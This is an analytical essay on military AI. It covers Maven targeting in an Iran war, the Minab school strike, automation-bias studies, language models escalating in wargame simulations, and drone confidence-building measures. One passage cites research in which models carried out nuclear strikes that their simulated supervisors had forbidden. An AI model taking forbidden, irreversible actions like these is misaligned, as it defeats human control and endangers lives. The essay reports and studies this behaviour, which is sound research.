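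Language models let users ask questions about all this data in ordinary English and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude did this work in Maven when the war began. Defense One (2026) says many reports were misleading about Claude's role, because it was only one part of a larger system. Maven also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike, according to press reports that The Decoder summarised.

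An analyst can stop an attack by rejecting the label, an officer by leaving the object off the target list, and a commander by withholding the order. But these checks may depend on one another. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch 80 per cent of errors working alone. If they check independently, fewer than 1 per cent of errors get past all three. If the second and third trust the first, 20 per cent do.

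Maven often labels objects incorrectly. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then.

### Thirteen thousand targets

American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the White House's total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

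It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. The United States had known about many of the targets for years, and it also needed enough aircraft and missiles to hit them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

It's unclear how carefully anyone could check each target at that pace. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with half on duty at any time, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time. That might be enough for a missile launcher in open desert, but too little for a building in a town. The real number of reviewers in the Iran war isn't public, and they had probably checked many of the targets beforehand.

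Maven could also leave more time for checking. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That depends on whether commanders use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets, and in Iran they clearly attacked more.

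There is no public evidence that software advised President Donald Trump to start the war. The first-day attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, were a deliberate escalation. But Maven may have made it easier to continue the war. Klare writes that after an attack, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Commanders who run short of good targets have to consider what more bombing would achieve, and a steady supply of new ones makes it easier to put that off.

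*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes a similar criticism from Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. If so, accurate targeting advice may have encouraged false confidence about what the strikes would accomplish.

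### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts differ.

The school building had once been part of a military base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built separating it from the base, and the school later had a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion, noting that the military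 mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the school was a fixed site already in its records.

In September, a Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. An American analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

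On this account, the misidentification of the school as a base came from the military's own records, not from AI, but over-reliance on Maven helped it go uncorrected. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, therefore overstates AI's role, but the early claims that AI had nothing to do with the strike were also too strong. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is compatible with both reports.

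The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically check target lists against public sources such as Google Maps. This might have prevented the strike by alerting someone to the school, but only if that person had time to look into the alert.

The strike came at the start of a full-scale war, so its effect on escalation is hard to separate from that of the day's other events. The effect would be easier to see in a smaller conflict. When India struck nine sites in Pakistan in May 2025, it said it had chosen them to avoid escalation. If one had turned out to be a school full of children, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe that India hit it because of outdated data.

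### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

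Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source was fully tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

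People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some soldiers more confident in a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

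In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for the cadets.

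Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets followed the AI when it was wrong. Sensibly, the cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the source was fully tested, and cared little whether it was a person or a machine.

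Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. They also answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. And none of them had commanded troops in a war.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that about 45 per cent of the public and 44 per cent of the cadets rejected correct advice. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. If about 258 of those rounds came with correct advice, and cadets were initially right as often as in practice, only about 60 rounds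 had a mistake to correct. In roughly half of those, the cadets kept their wrong answer. They still wasted a lot of good advice, but as a share of all the correct advice they received, it was much less than 44 per cent.

The experiment measured what people did when a machine gave wrong advice, so it also couldn't test the kind of error reported at Minab. In that case, Central Command staff reportedly failed to question a target because the machine gave no warning. This kind of error is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts staff to check the target again.

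### Rejecting a machine that is right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought an Iranian fighter was attacking. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own judgement instead.

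The ship's software was partly at fault, as *Machine Failing* argues, and correct information is of limited use if people in the middle of a battle can't easily find or understand it. But the case shows that putting a human in charge doesn't always make an attack less likely. A rule that let the crew fire only if the machine's information supported an attack might have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected the school at Minab.

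Officers taught about the Minab error may become too suspicious of software, while those taught about the Vincennes error may trust it too much. They need to know when a particular system tends to fail, which is more useful than general suspicion or trust.

### Language models as national leaders

Deciding whether to threaten a rival usually has no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft, so researchers study language models in invented crises and record how far the models escalate. Much of this work builds on an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the experiment's design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

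In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 days. Every day each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no triggering event. All five escalated, often suddenly, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback.

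Those models are now very old, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that 12 newer ones also sometimes took catastrophic actions in simulations, including nuclear strikes that their supervisors had forbidden, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem (cited in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets three models chose in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked some civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 fewer than one. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. A model that seems careful at the start of a conflict may therefore need testing again under conditions that arise later.

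### A few words in the prompt

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They repeated the version of Rivera's game that began with no crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and adding fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions.

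| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than telling it what scholars know about escalation. It also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in ten ordinary runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

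The results show that a model's aggression in one of these games depends partly on how the researchers set it up, but they come from one small model and ten runs of each version. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. A commander wouldn't want that adviser either, and a rival that knew about it might demand more.

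The ease of the fix is also worrying, because if a sentence about de-escalation can halve a model's escalation score, a frightened staff officer's description of the crisis might raise it. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more consistent without improving them, so a model whose most likely answer is a missile strike would recommend the strike more often.

### Newer models and nuclear threats

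Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included random accidents that made an action more aggressive than its player intended, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

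At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. When a model took a nuclear step, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

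No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but to end a real crisis, leaders usually need to offer something as well. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game. With one, its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and it won three-quarters of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a test without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it would be in a crisis.

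A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, about half of them crises. It varied the country receiving the advice and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

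The difference probably comes largely from the set-up. Payne's models competed against an opponent over many turns, and each escalation gave the other side a reason to go further. Jensen's models answered one question at a time, with no opponent responding. A real AI adviser would fall between the two, because it would give separate recommendations but see the results of earlier ones. Neither study therefore gives a usable estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

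Jensen's most useful finding may be how often the models contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them receives that advice. That officer may not know that the others got a different answer.

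The models also gave different advice to different countries in identical situations. On average they recommended nuclear options to North Korea in 31 per cent of answers, to Pakistan in 20 per cent and to the United States in about 10 per cent. This may partly reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the differences could be dangerous if two rivals both used such models and each expected the other to receive cautious advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models recommend nuclear options more often, by four to eight percentage points.

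Since models differ so much, replacing one could change the advice a headquarters receives. The Pentagon began moving away from Claude in 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Maven's users might hardly notice a new model if the interface stayed the same, but they could no longer learn much from tests of the old one.

### Are people any more cautious?

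A model's aggression is worrying mainly if the people it advises would otherwise have been more careful. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also did not act differently when the researchers changed the characters of the people they were simulating. A model may therefore behave in much the same way whether it is asked to simulate a cautious general or a reckless one.

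Researchers have done too little to repeat this comparison with newer models. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Human experts disagree with one another and may change their minds, so researchers cannot tell whether 43 per cent agreement is poor or fairly normal without asking officers the same questions.

Even a model that is more aggressive than any general would matter only if people followed it. Suppose its advice is more aggressive than the commander's own plan in one decision out of five, and the commander gives way one time in ten. It would then make 2 per cent of decisions more aggressive. Over 30 decisions in a crisis, the chance of at least one such change would be

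1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

This calculation does not include attacks that the commander might call off on the same model's advice. In Jensen's study, for instance, Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of answers.

Researchers can run simulations thousands of times to find weaknesses, such as whether a model changes its advice under a deadline, contradicts itself or never proposes a concession. But simulations can't reproduce a headquarters, where lawyers, intelligence officers and political leaders argue over a plan and the model has access to classified documents and special instructions. A model may also treat an invented crisis as a game to win, which would make it seem more aggressive than it would be in a real one. On the other hand, an exhausted staff in a real crisis may question a model less than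 researchers hope.

A better experiment would randomly assign teams of officers to work through a crisis with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser, and compare their decisions. Some of the advice should be wrong, some needlessly aggressive, and some good but unwelcome. The aircraft experiments show how people respond to advice, and the simulations show what advice models give, but neither shows how people respond to a model's advice when making decisions about war.

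### How conventional AI could lead to nuclear escalation

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over nuclear use, including the United States and China, which affirmed it together in 2024. Chernavskikh and Palayer explain in a paper for SIPRI that this may not be enough, because AI in conventional forces can also create dangers such as shorter decision times and opaque recommendations.

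In 38 days of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, by the White House's count. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but in a war with a nuclear state, some of those command posts might also control nuclear forces, and some of the radars might warn of a nuclear attack. Posen identified this problem in the Cold War, but faster targeting could allow in a day the strikes that planners then expected to take much longer. The state under attack would have less time to work out whether its enemy was trying to disarm it.

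A country under attack might move its nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. The attacker's software could correctly detect the movement and rank the missiles as urgent targets, but be unable to tell whether the enemy was hiding them or preparing to fire. Even with people making every nuclear decision, a commander who couldn't see why the system had ranked the missiles so highly, and had only minutes before they disappeared, might think it safer to attack.

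The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Maven shows that software can greatly speed up conventional targeting, and Minab suggests that staff may expect it to catch errors it doesn't check for. Payne's games support the worry about deadlines, though only for models acting as leaders. There is no real case of a nuclear power moving closer to nuclear use because of a rival's AI.

AI could also interrupt the chain. Better surveillance might show that the missiles were only dispersing, and a system that listed command posts with nuclear roles could warn planners against attacking them. Someone would have to build in that warning and keep the list up to date, the kind of work that failed at Minab.

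## Which agreements and safeguards would lower the risk?

When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the two armies had a hotline, but India didn't use it. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. Such measures can help when both governments want to avoid a fight, but they do little about a leader who wants one. South Korean courts found that Yoon Suk Yeol wanted one when he sent drones over Pyongyang.

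| Failure | Measure that might prevent it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A stray drone looks like an attack | Hotline, and a warning that the operator has lost control | Hotlines are common but often slow or unused; loss-of-control warnings are untested |
| Routine manoeuvres look like a threat | Agreed rules of conduct, with regular reviews | Good for crewed ships and aircraft, untested for autonomous ones |
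| Two sides quarrel over flights during a truce | Ceasefire terms on airspace, with observers | Short and mixed |
| An autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target near a border | Geographic limits and human approval | Untested as an agreement between rivals |
| A crew shoots at a harmless drone | No-drone zones and graduated rules for firing | Familiar for crewed aircraft, little evidence for drones |
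| Software launches a nuclear weapon | Pledges of human control | Several pledges, no means of checking them |

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

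The agreement requires pilots to take great care when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and bans them from staging mock attacks, performing aerobatics over ships or dropping hazardous objects near them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working, according to FAS.

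The annual review continued even in years when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in just over a week, and that two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then say the agreement had lapsed, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans attended but declined the usual lavish entertainment, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

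In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that American delegates had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the reviews "and those practices stopped." The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman's praise carries some weight because he was a hawk who wanted a much bigger fleet to fight the Soviet Navy.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships still shouldered American ones aside in the 1980s. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the agreement, since relations between the two countries also changed for other reasons. The agreement was better at correcting habits than at stopping a crisis quickly, because a complaint might wait months for the next review. The two navies were still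 holding reviews in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

### A version for autonomous systems

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had been crewed. An amendment could extend the agreement to uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have saved the drone, because a state can still break such rules on purpose.

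In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave, especially at sea and in the air. States' armed forces would directly share information about autonomous systems they might deploy in disputed areas. They would also consult each other about unexplained behaviour and might have a hotline for incidents in progress.

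Before sending an autonomous patrol boat through a disputed strait, a state could tell the rival navy the dates and area of the patrol, how the boat gives way to other ships, and how close it will come to a warship. If the boat then turned sharply towards a frigate, the frigate's captain would know that this wasn't normal behaviour and could ask whether anyone had ordered it. The answer might be a lie, but the captain would still have a reason to consider a malfunction.

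Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Rivals would have to trust these markings, because software isn't visible in the way that missiles are when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show them. A state could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous and later blame the software for an attack it had ordered. Even honest markings could mislead, because many systems switch between modes. In 2003 an American officer misjudged how the army's own Patriot launchers would respond to an order to get ready, and a foreign captain looking at a coloured light would know much less about a system than that officer did.

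CNAS's 2024 report concentrates on what a rival can observe, which includes a drone's position, speed, altitude, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. A rival can't readily tell whether a person or software is in control, how the drone will respond to an attack, or even which state owns it. A rule that drones must stay five kilometres from the other side's ships is therefore practical, while a rule that a person must approve every shot depends on trust. However, the second rule would do more to prevent the kind of wrongful shot that could start a fight.

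A drone agreement would also lack an incentive that helped the 1972 agreement. A captain who steered too close to a Soviet destroyer endangered his own crew, so he had a reason to follow the rules even when he disliked them. That reason is much weaker for the operator of an uncrewed boat, who has no crew aboard to protect.

Even without an agreement, a state could announce how its autonomous systems will behave. CNAS discusses a "shoot-second" policy, in which these systems never fire first but fire back if attacked. If every state adopted this, no autonomous system would start a fight. But the policy would remove much of the advantage Lin-Greenberg sees in drones, that a government can lose one and choose not to respond. If a drone automatically returned fire at a crewed ship, an incident that had damaged only a machine could kill sailors within seconds. The policy also assumes that the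 software can recognise an attack correctly.

Rules that protect drones might remove a useful option, because leaders in a serious crisis may prefer shooting down a drone to attacking a ship. CNAS therefore expects that states might set the rules aside in such a crisis. Its draft measures would let either side suspend them at any time, except for a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. That makes the measures easier to sign but limits their value to calmer periods, when they might prevent a crisis.

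Little work has gone into developing confidence-building measures for autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on them, part of a project made possible by a $100,000 grant. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years combined.

China and the United States would be the obvious countries to start with. They already have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters have continued. CNAS argues that China treats military communication links as a reward for better American behaviour, so the links tend to close when they are most needed. It suggests that the United States and its allies first make a declaration about their own uncrewed systems, which wouldn't require Chinese consent.

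### Hotlines and rules for disputed borders

Even a simple rule against drones crossing a disputed border can cause an argument, because the two sides disagree about whose airspace a drone is in. This is less of a problem for ships, which usually meet in waters that neither side owns.

Limits on weapons can hold even when fighting breaks out. India and China's border agreements didn't prevent deadly clashes in the Himalayas in 2020, but the troops mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths. The agreements have since weakened, and some Indians now consider them almost meaningless.

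India and Pakistan's 1991 agreement on airspace requires them to report accidental violations promptly and bars their combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of each other's airspace. It counts reconnaissance planes as combat aircraft, so a government could argue that the limit covers large surveillance drones. But small quadcopters with a range of a few kilometres are useful only inside that ten-kilometre strip, and drones have kept crossing the border since the fighting of May 2025. The hotline has worked no better, since hours passed on the last day of that fighting between Pakistan's request for a call and the conversation that led to a ceasefire.

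A hotline for stray drones would have to work within minutes. A drone that loses its satellite signal ten kilometres from a border and flies at 100 kilometres an hour can reach it in six minutes. That is enough time for one duty officer to call another, but not for a message to pass through two foreign ministries. An operator who has lost control may be reluctant to admit it, especially if the drone was spying. A standard message giving only the drone's type, last position and heading would be less embarrassing than an explanation, and would still warn the other side before the drone arrived.

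The Thai–Cambodian ceasefire of 27 December 2025 shows how ordinary truce terms can apply to drones. Its 16 points, printed in full in the Thai government's *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire*, don't mention drones, but point 6 bars provocative actions, including "military activities to enter the other side's air space". Other points provide for ASEAN observers, local coordination units to deal with incidents, and direct lines between the defence ministers and between the military chiefs.

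Thailand accused Cambodia of breaking these terms with drones the following night, and the two governments agreed to investigate. Cambodia's defence ministry then denied that Cambodia had flown any, according to RTHK's *Thai army accuses Cambodia of violating truce* (2025). The ministry said the authorities had banned drone flights along the border, according to Newswav's *Thailand accuses Cambodia of breaching new ceasefire with 250 drone flights*.

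The two governments were talking within a day, which was the agreement's aim. But point 11 made the return of Cambodian prisoners depend on the ceasefire holding, so Thailand could treat disputed drone flights as grounds for keeping the prisoners. A better clause would specify which drones it covers and how far they must stay from the line. It would also make a violation grounds for calling in the observers, not for suspending the rest of the deal.

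Point 6 was used again when Cambodia cited it in a formal protest, saying that a Thai military helicopter had flown about 400 metres into Cambodian airspace on 3 September 2026 (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Protests Thai Military Helicopter Incursion into Cambodian Airspace*, 2026). Border officials from both countries met later that month to discuss the December agreement, with ASEAN observers present. The procedures are evidently still working, but neither incident killed anyone, so they haven't been tested by a deadly one.

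A joint no-drone zone would be clearer than a rule about airspace, because any drone inside it would be a violation, whoever owned the ground below. Thailand and Cambodia have each restricted drone flights on their own side at times. RYT9 reports that Thailand's remaining limits apply to licensed drone operators. These limits mean fewer harmless drones that a nervous soldier might mistake for hostile ones, but a joint zone would also have to bind both armies.

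States may refuse to keep their drones out of an area because doing so could look like giving up their claim to it. CNAS therefore expects zones without drones to work best where both sides already accept that the land is in dispute. Under the Thai–Cambodian agreement, all arrangements are without prejudice to where the border runs, and similar wording could help here.

Armed groups won't sign these agreements, and some would gladly start a fight between two states, but an agreement between the states can make that harder. If both armies report their own flights, a drone that neither has reported probably belongs to somebody else, or to a state that is cheating. The United States and Mexico went further during Operation High Eagle, when each country's forces worked against smugglers' drones from its own side. Such cooperation requires both governments to want the armed group to fail. Pakistan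 and Afghanistan disagree about that, so they might use a hotline only to repeat the same accusations more quickly.

### Global rules in December 2026

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, though China and Russia weren't among them at the launch. It calls for realistic testing, training that covers automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. Armies that followed these practices would be less likely to repeat the Patriot shootdowns. But the declaration isn't binding and nobody checks compliance, so it mostly helps cautious officials argue their case to colleagues.

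In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS had observed in January 2021 that a state loses little if its rival cheats on such a promise, because the state would probably sign only if it already intended to keep people in charge. By the same reasoning, the promise may change little. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter in case it lost its leaders that way, though accounts differ on how the system worked.

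The US–China statement also leaves open whether a vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon must have a crew. Russia has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a separate ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms.

Countries negotiate on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. Dorian Burkhalter of Swissinfo reported that the members had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles. By then more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

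The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding until afterwards. The conference's Swiss chair defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

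The experts now have a mandate to write an actual instrument, but the consensus rule lets any member block it again in 2028. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporting or open to a binding instrument could negotiate one elsewhere, though it wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

Even a strong treaty would only partly reduce the risk of war at a disputed border, because its supporters mainly want to protect people, such as wounded soldiers whom a machine might not recognise as out of the fight. If a weapon correctly identified a rival's radar and destroyed it, the strike could start a war even if it broke no humanitarian rule.

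### Safeguards that need no partner

A state can limit where its drones fly with software that compares a drone's position with a stored map and turns it back before it reaches a set line. This fails if the drone is wrong about its position, which is how jamming and spoofing send drones astray. To avoid accidents, the state should set the line well back from the border and program the drone to turn round or land soon after it loses the signal.

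A state could also require human approval for every attack within, say, 20 kilometres of a border, and make its weapons hold fire if they lose contact with their operators. The neighbour couldn't verify this, but the state would still benefit because it would be less likely to start a war by mistake. However, an enemy could stop the weapons from firing by jamming the link. That may be acceptable on a quiet border, but a brigade under attack would probably abandon the rule, since drone units are already under pressure to let software choose targets.

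Rules for firing on intruding drones could restore some of the steps that crews take before firing on piloted aircraft. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, teams facing a drone were more likely to skip warnings because nobody was aboard to receive them. A crew can still call the other side's duty officer, check for a loss-of-control message and see whether the drone is heading towards anything important.

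Delay can cost lives, so the rules should depend on how much time the crew has. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres a minute. If a base detects it ten kilometres away and needs one minute to shoot it down, the crew has three minutes for checks. If the drone first appears at two kilometres, it will arrive in 48 seconds and the crew should fire at once.

The number of deaths caused by waiting also depends on how many intruders are armed. Suppose 2 per cent are, checking makes an armed drone 10 percentage points more likely to get through, and each one that does kills five people. Waiting then causes an average of one death for every 100 intruders. If a border conflict would kill 200 people, roughly the toll in May 2025, waiting prevents more deaths than it causes as long as it averts more than one conflict in every 20,000 intrusions. If half of the intruders are armed,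 it would have to avert more than one conflict in every 800 intrusions.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Poland loosened its rules during a war next door and why doing the same on a quieter border would be dangerous. A government that adopts patient rules in peacetime should decide in advance what would end them and tell its neighbour, so that the neighbour doesn't learn of the change only after one of its aircraft is shot down.
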